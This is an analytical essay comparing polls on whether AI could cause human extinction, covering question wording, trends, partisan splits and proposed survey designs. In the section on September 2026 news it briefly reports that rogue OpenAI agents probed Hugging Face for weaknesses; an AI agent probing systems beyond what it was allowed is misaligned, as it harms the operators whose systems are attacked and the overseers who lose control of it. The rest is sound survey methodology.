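Nearly every poll on AI extinction names AI as the cause, and naming it probably produces some of the reported concern. Alien invasion gives a rough idea of how much, since 25% of respondents were concerned about that. Concern about AI was well above this, at 46%, so people weren't just reacting to the mention of any cause. But subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because some people may sincerely worry about aliens and because AI already exists.

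### Which kinds of context matter most

The largest differences came from changing what people were judging or choosing between. Naming a cause, making people pick one threat, or offering a different alternative to a ban changed results by around 40 points. Many of these differences reflect reasonable answers to different questions, so the remedy is to report the question and the alternatives along with the percentage.

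Introductory text and human-like language had much smaller effects in randomized tests, usually a few points or nothing detectable. YouGov's two polls suggest that earlier questions also matter little for concern about extinction, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The gap between Monmouth's and Rethink Priorities' results is as large as any of the others, and nobody knows how much of it came from the description of AI. A pollster could find out cheaply by giving half of one sample Monmouth's description and the other half a plain one, with the same answer options for both.

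## Comparing the main polls since 2023

No pollster seems to have run an experiment that varies the question, the answers and the context together. The next best thing is to compare the existing polls that have most in common. The table covers the main American ones. YouGov's concern question has one row for several polls, including *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and YouGov (2025). In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov also asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and that result has its own row. Words in quotation marks come from a questionnaire or the pollster's own account, and everything else is a paraphrase.

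| Poll | Who answered | What people responded to | Time limit | No opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 805 adults, random sample, telephone | Worry that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | "Eventually" | – | 55% worried |
| YouGov, April 2023 to April 2026 | 1,000 to 20,810 adults per poll, opt-in panel | Concern over the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | None | 11–18% | 36–46% concerned |
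| YouGov, second poll of April 2023 | 1,000 adults, opt-in panel | How likely AI is to end humanity | None | – | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults, opt-in panel | How likely AI is to cause extinction | 10 years; 50 years | – | 9%; 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 adults, opt-in panel | Agreement with the CAIS statement | None | 12% neutral | 59% agreed |
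| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Adults, opt-in panel | – | – | – | 53%, as reported |
| Jain, for *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | None mentioned | – | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | None mentioned | Up to 15% | 63% moderate or higher |
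| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | None mentioned | – | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults, national sample | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | None | 2% | 73% concerned |

Results ranged from 9% to 44% in polls on how likely extinction was, and from 36% to 73% in polls on worry, concern or the size of the risk. So it matters what a poll measures, but the two ranges overlap, and results from polls of the same kind can still differ by more than 30 points. Only Rethink Priorities set a deadline, and its nearer deadline produced the lowest result in the table.

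A poll percentage is hard to interpret without the wording of the question. The 53% from Yahoo's poll, for example, could mean that 53% of Americans were concerned about extinction, thought it possible or thought it likely, and each reading would put the poll in a different part of the table.

British polls are hard to compare with American ones. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People can find the prospect realistic without being concerned about it, so a gap between the British and American percentages wouldn't show that one country feared AI more. The British surveys about the most likely causes of extinction are also hard to compare, because they had respondents weigh AI against other threats.

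### Pairs of similar polls

Politico and Quinnipiac both polled adults in September 2026 about something AI "could" do. Politico asked about destroying humanity and got 63%, while Quinnipiac asked about threatening humanity's survival and got 73%. The gap may partly reflect Politico's stronger wording, but the two polls also recorded very different numbers of people without an opinion. In the Politico poll, according to The Express Tribune, 17% called the outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves 15% who presumably had no opinion.

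If those 15% had no opinion, 74% of the people who gave an answer saw at least a moderate risk (63 out of 85). That matches the 74% who were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll (73 out of 98, again counting only people who gave an answer), so the choice between "destroy" and "threaten" may have made no difference. If the 15% had instead chosen some answer between "moderate" and "very small", wording could account for the whole ten-point gap.

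Two YouGov polls from 2026 are more closely matched. In one, 41% of people were at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In the other, conducted that spring, YouGov asked about AI in nearly the same words, and the figure was 45%. AI is a technology, so concern about technology in general should be at least as common as concern about AI. This pattern resembles the earlier finding that people worry more about a named cause than about extinction in general, but the gap is small enough to be chance. If both polls had a margin of error of 3.8 points, the margin for the difference would be 5.4, so naming AI may have added nothing and is unlikely to have added more than about 9 points.

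In the same two polls, people were slightly less sure what to say about AI than about an unspecified technology. The share who didn't say whether they were concerned was 18% for AI and about 14% for the unspecified technology.

Questions about policy can produce larger gaps than either of these pairs. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. As in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the available options seem to have greatly affected the answers.

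### From 27% to 73%

The widest gap between two recent polls is 46 points, between *The Argument*'s 27% and Quinnipiac's 73%. YouGov's spring 2026 figure of 45% falls between them.

*The Argument* finished its interviews only two months after YouGov did, and well before the September news. It polled registered voters and YouGov polled adult citizens, but that difference can't explain the 18-point gap. If three-quarters of adults are registered and 27% of registered adults answered yes, 99% of unregistered adults would have had to answer yes to bring the total to 45%.

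The gap could still come from the question wording, the answer options or how each firm recruits respondents. Asking about concern rather than likelihood seems to make little difference. When YouGov asked one sample both questions in April 2023, 46% were concerned about extinction and 44% thought it likely. YouGov's 44% and *The Argument*'s 27% are 17 points apart even though both measure likelihood without a deadline.

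Americans may have come to think extinction less likely between 2023 and 2026, although they were about as concerned as before. It is more probable that the surrounding questions affected the answers, since YouGov asked its question in a long series about the end of humanity, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give. The change in wording from "concerned" to "likely" therefore probably explains part of the 18-point difference, but not necessarily all of it.

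Leaving out people with no opinion reduces the upper 28 points to 20. The September news may account for a few more. YouGov's September figures, 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, don't give a total, but if each group makes up three in ten adults and everyone else stayed at 45%, the total would be close to 50%, or 5 points higher than in the spring. That would leave about 15 points attributable to the wording and to differences in sampling.

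In September, even the liberals in YouGov's poll were less concerned than the average adult in Quinnipiac's, so timing alone can't explain why Quinnipiac's figure is so high.

### The YouGov trend

YouGov's concern question avoids most of these difficulties because the firm, the type of panel and the wording have hardly changed. The table also shows how many Americans told YouGov, at about the same time, that AI's effects on society would be negative.

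| Date | Very concerned about AI ending the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | Not sure | Expected negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 46% | 13% | – |
| November 2023 | 18% | 43% | 11% | – |
| Late 2024 | – | 36% | – | 34% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | – | 40% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 43% | – | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 45% | 18% | 46% |

Concern fell after 2023 but had returned to almost exactly its earlier level by the spring of 2026. The 36% figure comes second-hand from MarketingProfs, but YouGov itself reported the 37% figure for March 2025, which is enough to show the dip.

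The rise from 37% to 43% in the following three months is barely statistically significant, assuming each poll had a margin of error of 4 points, which is roughly what YouGov gives for June. The margin is 1.96 standard errors, so each poll has a standard error of 4/1.96, or 2.04 points. The difference between two independent polls then has a standard error of √(2.04² + 2.04²), or about 2.9 points. The 6-point rise is 2.08 times this, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would differ by at least 6 points about 4% of the time.

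Rounding alone could change whether the rise passes the test. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded rise could have been anywhere from 5 to 7 points, and it needed to be at least 5.7 to pass. YouGov also compares many answers from one poll to the next, so a few will pass by chance.

The next result in the table, 45% in spring 2026, is better evidence that the rise was real. It is 8 points, or 2.8 standard errors, above the March 2025 figure, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the increase from 43% to 45% is well within sampling error.

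The 6-point rise in concern about extinction may have been part of a broader rise in concern about AI. Between March and June 2025, the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose by 7 points. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact each rose by 5. YouGov picked these four concerns because they had risen, so they exaggerate how general the change was, but the rise in concern about extinction still seems unremarkable beside them. By spring 2026, all four were within a point of their June levels, and concern about extinction had also levelled off.

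One would expect this if many people answered from a general feeling about AI. But that feeling didn't determine every answer. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% by June 2025, then rose to 41% in spring 2026. People can evidently become more pessimistic about AI and society while becoming less worried about their own industry.

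The makeup of those concerned also changed greatly between 2023 and 2026, although the totals were similar. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 found a wide age gap, which had disappeared three years later.

| Age | Concerned, April 2023 | Concerned, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 44% |

The age groups are small, with 282 and 209 people in 2026. If each group had about 200 people in each poll, the margin of error for a change within it would be about 10 points before weighting, and both changes are larger. Careless answers from young panel members may have inflated the 60%, but they can't explain why older people became more concerned.

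Americans had not made up their minds in 2023, although the totals alone, 46% and 45%, suggest they had. Some people had moved into an older age group in the meantime, but a public with fixed views would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that concern about AI had been growing for years and was still rising among young adults, who feared for jobs. Young adults seem to have become more worried about AI but less worried that it will end the human race. For them, at least, the extinction question was measuring something besides their general feeling about AI.

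Experience with AI may have affected how concerned people were. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This counts against the idea that only people who knew nothing about AI feared it. However, frequent users at the time were probably younger than average, so the difference may reflect the same age gap.

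### The news of September 2026

The polls with the highest recent figures came after an unusual run of news. In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to Landymore, the researcher said the people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

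On 16 September, The Express Tribune published a report by the news agency Anadolu on these warnings. The agency also noted that President Trump was dismissing talk of existential risk and treating AI as an economic and technological priority. The newspaper also reported that day that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack.

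The polling firm Public First began its interviews for Politico on 13 September, within days of the resignation and the essay. CBS News published its poll on the 18th, and Quinnipiac released its results on the 30th with an introduction that mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Respondents could have picked up the idea of dangerous AI that month without a pollster suggesting it.

The 63% and 73% figures have no earlier readings to compare with, so they don't show whether the warnings increased concern. Quinnipiac does report an earlier reading for another question. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If the warnings made people more afraid for human survival, they did so without worsening views of AI in daily life.

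Some respondents may have based their answers on warnings from AI leaders. About half of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and 26% thought such warnings were marketing. Trusting the people who build a technology when they call it dangerous is reasonable, but answers based on that trust add no independent support to the warnings.

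Many respondents may also have been thinking about people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Its question about human survival covers both, so the 73% would include someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon as well as someone who fears that AI will escape human control.

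AI extinction may no longer be a low-salience subject. AI itself had been salient for some time. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 76% of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, about the same as in the spring. By mid-September, stories about AI and the end of humanity were also easy to find.

AI extinction risk was no longer an obscure subject by September 2026, so a pollster was less likely than in April 2023 to be introducing people to the idea. It was still a low priority, since voters ranked AI low among the issues in the November midterms.

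### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest change in YouGov's series is among liberals, whose concern rose 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. Concern among conservatives barely moved. Even if each poll had interviewed only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 8 points before weighting, so the rise is too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

Other polls show smaller or larger divisions, depending on the date and the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist*, found the largest division.

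| Poll | What people said | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% of Democrats | 36% of Republicans | 5 |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's September 2026 poll | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
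| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

All three gaps from September are wider than those from earlier in the year, which suggests that much of the division was new. But the comparison is rough. Party and ideology overlap but aren't the same, and liberals may have diverged from conservatives before Democrats diverged from Republicans. The spring gap of 4 points also has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The 24-point gap counts only people who chose "very serious", so it may partly reflect how readily each side chooses strong answers.

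One interpretation is that opinions are becoming firmer as people learn more about AI. They stop guessing, and their answers start to follow from their other beliefs. Liberals may be more suspicious of large companies or keener on regulation, and so take the danger more seriously once they have thought about it. If so, fewer people should say they aren't sure, and more should choose the strongest answers.

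YouGov's figures up to the spring of 2026 show no sign of opinion becoming firmer. The share who weren't sure rose from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in spring 2026, and the share who were very concerned was 18% both times. Opinion may have become firmer later, during the summer or in September.

On the other reading, people are taking cues from their own political side. Trump was dismissing the danger while Democrats were starting to campaign on it. On 16 September, for example, Common Dreams reported that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. A liberal who had never thought much about extinction could have learned that month which answer was associated with liberals.

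Opinion on data centers shifted in both parties, unlike opinion on extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose between early spring and summer 2026, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. One would expect similar shifts in both parties if people were reacting to something they could see for themselves. The shift in only one party on extinction fits better with people listening to different leaders.

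Cue-taking does not easily explain some of the evidence, however. The September warnings came first from people inside the AI industry, not from Democrats. Sixty percent of Trump's own voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, although Trump had played down the danger. And conservatives' concern stayed at 44% when it might have been expected to fall. The warnings may have raised it while Trump lowered it, but that explanation is convenient and no poll has tested it.

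Concern about AI has also grown in Britain, where American parties have little influence. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the rise after the week of warnings. In an undated study, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that builds tools for better reasoning, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8% of the differences between people. Both results are about AI in general, and they suggest that party politics is not the main source of worry about it, though party politics could still have divided liberals from conservatives on extinction.

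Some of the rise may also come from changes in who called themselves liberal between 2023 and 2026. If some worried moderates had begun to do so, concern among liberals would have risen without anyone changing their mind about AI. This could explain a few of the 19 points, but hardly all of them.

Cue-taking explains the split better than firmer opinions do, mainly because uncertainty had been growing and only one side moved. But cue-taking can also lead to firmer opinions. Someone who takes up a concern because a senator voiced it may then read about it and still hold it years later.

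It is unclear whether the rise among liberals outlasted the September news. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be* (2026) was conducted on 5 November, but it asked about society, not extinction. The two measures have often moved together, but among young adults, worry about AI has grown while concern about extinction has fallen. A better test would be to repeat YouGov's concern question in a month without news of resignations or rogue agents. If liberals were still near 61%, that would mean the news had changed their views, whereas a fall back towards 50% would mean it had mostly brought the issue to mind for a while.

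## Designing a poll that measures considered views

A pollster could learn much more from five questions than from repeating YouGov's question in a quiet month. Repeating it would show whether people were still concerned, but not how many of them had thought about the matter before they were asked.

| | Question | Answers | Why ask it this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What, if anything, do you think could cause the human race to die out?" | The person's own words, with no limit on the number of causes | Anyone who mentions AI here had the idea before the pollster raised it. |
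| 2 | "Some people have thought about whether AI could cause human extinction, and others haven't. Before today, how much had you thought about it?" | Not at all; a little; a fair amount; a great deal | People who form an opinion on the spot can say so without embarrassment. |
| 3 | "How likely or unlikely is it that AI will cause human extinction, leaving nobody alive, within the next 50 years?" | Very likely; fairly likely; fairly unlikely; very unlikely; impossible; I have no opinion | Everyone considers the same outcome and period, and nobody has to agree with a statement or invent an opinion. |
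| 4 | "How certain are you of that answer?" | Just a guess; slightly certain; fairly certain; very certain | One person who says "fairly likely" may be guessing while another has a settled view. |
| 5 | "How important is this issue to you?" | 0 to 10, with the same question about living costs and health care, in random order | People can think extinction likely and still care more about other things. |

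A weakness of question 2 is that someone who claims to have thought about AI extinction may then feel obliged to have a view on it. In the British experiment with invented laws, people who had just claimed an interest in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a bill that didn't exist. A pollster could check for this effect by asking a random half of the sample question 2 after question 3.

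Question 4 should measure only certainty, because a person can be very sure of something and still be willing to change their mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* combined the two in the confidence scale used at the Harvard book talk, where the top answer was "completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)".

Question 5 includes other issues because a score of 7 means little if the person gives everything else a 9. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for an organisation launched by the former congressional candidate Alex Bores. Half the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about.

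Polls about policy can apply a stricter test by asking people how upset they would be if they didn't get their way. *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls* (Moore, 2011) describes a poll about adding bicycle lanes in New York. It asked supporters how upset they would be if the city didn't add the lanes, and opponents how upset they were that it was adding them. Moore counted people who weren't upset as having no opinion, which put a majority of New Yorkers in that group. Two other polls at about the same time didn't offer an explicit "no opinion" answer and found that only 6% or 7% of people had no opinion.

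Moore's test is probably too strict, because someone can mildly favour bicycle lanes and not be upset if they aren't built. It also wouldn't work for question 3, since nearly everyone would be upset by human extinction. But a pollster could use it in a question about a proposed pause in AI development.

The answers are most useful in combination. Suppose 30 of 100 people call extinction likely, 18 of those 30 have thought about it at least a fair amount, and 10 of those 18 are fairly or very certain. The pollster can report that 30% call extinction likely and that 10% seem to hold this as a considered view. The 10% is provisional, because one interview can't show whether people would give the same answer later.

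Before using the questions, the pollster should try them on a few people and ask what they took the words to mean. Researchers who survey the public about AI seem to rarely do this. Tahaei and colleagues found that 38 of the 44 papers they reviewed lacked feedback from participants at the design stage.

### What to vary at random

The wording above is one of several reasonable choices, so the pollster should also measure how much the answers depend on it. The table lists four features to vary.

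| Feature | One version | The other version | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in question 3 | 10 years | 50 years | The share who say "likely". If it is the same, people may be ignoring the date. |
| Introduction before question 3 | None | One argument that AI could cause extinction and one that it couldn't | The share who say "likely", and the share with no opinion |
| Answer scale in question 3 | Phrases | A percentage | Which percentages correspond to which phrases |
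| Statement at the end of the survey | "AI will cause human extinction within the next 50 years" | "AI will not cause human extinction within the next 50 years" | The share who agree with the original and the share who disagree with its reverse. A higher first figure suggests acquiescence. |

The open question has to come before the introduction, which would otherwise give respondents the idea of AI extinction. The statement comes last so that it can't influence the other answers.

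Answers in words can't be compared directly with percentages, but the two groups are random, so their opinions should be about the same. If 40% of one group choose "very unlikely" or "impossible", and 40% of the other group give 2% or less, then "very unlikely" probably means about 2% or less to most people. This assumes that the scale doesn't affect what people think the chance is, which is doubtful given how far the graduates' estimates fell when Karger's team asked for odds. A third group answering in odds would help show how much the result depends on the format.

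### How many people this takes

Suppose the pollster wants to detect a 5-point difference between two versions, with results near 50%. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The pollster also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. In 80% of repeated experiments, the measured difference will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. So the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

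For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/*n*). Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 times this gives

*n* = 2.80² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The experiment therefore needs about 1,570 people per version, or 3,140 in all. Weighting increases this number. For example, *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, has a published margin of error of 4.0 points, while the formula for a simple random sample gives 3.1. The square of that ratio is about 1.7, so weighting seems to have increased the variance by that factor, almost exactly as it did in Annenberg's survey. With the same increase, the experiment would need about 2,700 people per version (1.7 × 1,570).

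Most polls interview about 1,000 people, so each of two versions of a question gets about 500 respondents. With the same weighting, such a poll has only about a 23% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference between the versions. The difference would have to be about 11.5 points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The typical academic survey is smaller, with a median sample of 607 in the papers Tahaei and colleagues reviewed.

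Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 500 people per version and the same weighting, a difference must reach about 8 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least 3 points. If the result isn't significant, the pollster may wrongly conclude that wording made no difference.

Detecting a change in a rare belief takes fewer people because percentages near zero vary less from sample to sample. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people per version, or 1,160 after allowing for weighting.

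The pollster could test all three features with one sample of about 5,400 people if a computer chose the period, the introduction and the final statement independently for each person. The 10-year and 50-year groups would then contain the same mix of introductions, so that mix couldn't explain a difference between them. The percentage scale needs a separate group, perhaps another 2,700 people, because the pollster can't combine answers given as percentages with answers given as phrases.

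To find out whether one feature changes the effect of another, for instance whether the introduction matters more when the period is 50 years, a pollster has to compare two differences, each based on half the sample. Detecting a gap of 5 points between them takes more than 21,000 people, about four times as many as detecting a simple difference of that size and slightly more than the 20,810 in YouGov's first poll of April 2023. YouGov could have used that poll to detect a simple difference of about 2.5 points between two wordings of the extinction question, at almost no extra cost.

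Firms that can't afford a large sample could repeat the same experiment in their regular polls. Six monthly polls of 1,000 people, each split evenly between two versions, would give 3,000 people per version. News might raise or lower concern from month to month, but it would affect both versions, so firms could still combine the monthly differences between them.

### Interviewing the same people three times

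Even a large experiment can't show whether people would give the same answers again, so the pollster also has to interview some of them three times. With only two interviews, the pollster can't tell whether an answer changed because the person's opinion changed or because the answer was unreliable. A method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969 can separate the two using three interviews.

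Let *R* be the reliability of the answers, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in opinion. Let *S*₁₂ and *S*₂₃ be the correlations between people's real opinions in successive interviews. The correlations between their answers are then

- first and second interviews: *r*₁₂ = *R* × *S*₁₂
- second and third interviews: *r*₂₃ = *R* × *S*₂₃
- first and third interviews: *r*₁₃ = *R* × *S*₁₂ × *S*₂₃

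Real change accumulates over time, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third interviews more than the other two correlations, while unreliability lowers all three equally. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the last gives *R* = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃. The table shows three hypothetical results, all with a correlation of 0.60 between successive interviews.

| Correlation between first and third interviews | Reliability of answers | Stability of real opinions between successive interviews | Why answers changed |
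|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Only because they were unreliable |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Partly for each reason |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Only because people changed their minds |

A pollster who stopped after two interviews would see 0.60 in every case. Converse's panel resembled the top row, since answers predicted each other about as well after four years as after two. But that pattern could arise because everyone has a firm opinion and the question is bad, or because some people have firm opinions and others answer at random. Questions 2 and 4 help distinguish these explanations, because a bad question should make everyone's answers unsteady, including those of people who had thought about AI extinction and weren't guessing.

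The method assumes that answers are equally reliable in every interview, and that the interviews are far enough apart that people don't just remember what they said before. The four-month gap in Annenberg's panel is probably long enough.

The method also assumes that opinions don't change and then change back. Suppose some people were calm in June 2026, frightened by the news in September and calm again in December. Their June and December answers would match, so the method would treat their September answers as errors, even though their fear was real. The pollster should therefore avoid holding the middle interview in an unusual month, or add a fourth interview.

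Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If everyone's estimate rose by 10 points, the correlation would be perfect, so the pollster has to compare the averages as well.

This design needs fewer people than the wording experiment. With 1,000 people completing all three interviews and correlations like those in the middle row, the margin of error for reliability would be roughly 0.07 before weighting, which is small enough to tell the three rows apart. If 15% of participants drop out before each follow-up interview, the pollster has to start with about 1,400.

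### Opinion after learning and discussion

If re-interviews show that few people have a settled opinion about extinction risk from AI, a pollster could try to find out what people would think if they learned about it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling for this purpose. The organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a few days. They discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the same survey again.

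In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report on the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 British people about crime, and 301 of them came for a weekend of deliberation. Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions, when chance would produce two or three such changes. Support for sending more offenders to prison, for example, fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points.

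In the Manchester poll, average support for the death penalty barely moved, but only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer before and after deliberating. Luskin and colleagues count such individual changes as effects of deliberation even if they cancel out. Some of the changes probably came from unreliable answers, though, and the poll had no randomly assigned control group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Unreliability is less likely to explain the changes in the averages, since random errors should mostly cancel out.

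*Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or routine tendency for confident speakers to dominate the small groups or for the groups to push everyone towards one view. The changes in opinion also seem to last to some extent. Organisers at Stanford say they found some fading in earlier projects but also "some very surprising persistence".

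### Whether the briefing steers the result

A more serious objection is that whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can influence where participants end up. The legal scholar Richard Posner suspected that some supporters of deliberation mainly wanted to change political outcomes. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) tested for this kind of bias in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*. They took 65 survey statements on which deliberative polls had significantly changed opinion and had trained coders rate how liberal or conservative each one was. The ratings had almost no relationship with the direction of change (a correlation of 0.02), but participants did tend to move towards statements with a more international outlook (0.21).

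This is some evidence against a general political slant, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. It is weak evidence about any single briefing, because briefings slanted to the left and to the right would cancel out across 65 statements while still misleading their own participants.

Stanford's organisers reply that balanced groups of advisers check the materials and that participants rate the materials very highly. The advisers are a real safeguard, but the ratings are weak evidence, because people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing has left out. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) favour deliberative polls as a standard for judging changes of opinion but concede that nobody can choose the information from a neutral standpoint.

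The problem is especially bad for AI extinction. In Karger's project, the worried and sceptical groups still disagreed widely about the risk by 2100 after studying the question at length. Someone writing a briefing that presents both views fairly would still have to decide how much space to give each, and whether to begin with the argument for danger or the reasons to doubt it.

The organisers could measure this influence by randomly assigning participants one of three briefings, written by worried experts, sceptical experts, or both groups together. If participants reached similar conclusions whichever briefing they read, the objection would be much weaker. A critic writing for openDemocracy proposed a related test to find out whether the briefing, the presentations or the discussions had the effect.

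Such experiments need far more people than the few hundred who usually attend a deliberative poll. Conversations with chatbots might be a cheaper way to inform people. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, some about a policy topic and others about travel. The policy conversations, which averaged about ten minutes, tended to move opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, while the travel conversations did not. Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chatbots didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. On AI extinction, the companies that make the chatbots also have a stake in the answer, so a pollster would have to test for bias even more carefully.

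### An evening at Harvard

Surveys of attendees before and after a Harvard book talk, using the same questions, show how much opinion about AI extinction can move in about an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

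Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people. The group's average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5.

People who knew less about the arguments changed their estimates more. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had previously heard a little about the arguments and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. They fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, though only two of the ten changed their answers. The groups had started with similar estimates. The pattern would fit with newcomers having less settled opinions, but participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when the discussion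 could have changed their sense of how much they had known.

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its estimates and reaction can't be taken to represent the public's. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People drawn to such a talk may be easier to persuade than others, or their views may change less because they are already worried. About half of the roughly 180 attendees either didn't take part in the survey or didn't complete both parts.

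The evening wouldn't have been a deliberative poll even with a random sample. Soares was the only expert on stage and helped write the study. There was no control group, and people who had just heard the case for danger may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, though they answered anonymously. Nobody re-interviewed them months later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

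### Recent public forums on AI

Organisers have held several public forums on AI since the start of 2025, but the published topics have mostly been closer to daily life than extinction risk is. The table includes forums described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and *People Shaping AI*, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

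| Forum | Participants | Main published topics |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 from across the US and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups | Work, health care, housing and consumer rights |
| Stanford and AI companies, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | How AI agents should behave |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 citizens | Data protection, the role of the state, education and work |
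| Edinburgh, spring 2026 | 99 people at a one-day assembly | Skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight |

The forum on AI agents came closest to the question of whether people could lose control of AI altogether, but it dealt with a much narrower issue. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, though they became more open to it if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

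In Peace Magazine's small discussion *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, the moderator asked directly whether AI posed a serious threat to humanity. The first four people to reply all thought the risk was serious, and one said that even a 2% or 5% risk would be unacceptable. A discussion with so little disagreement can't show what a cross-section of the public would conclude after hearing both sides.

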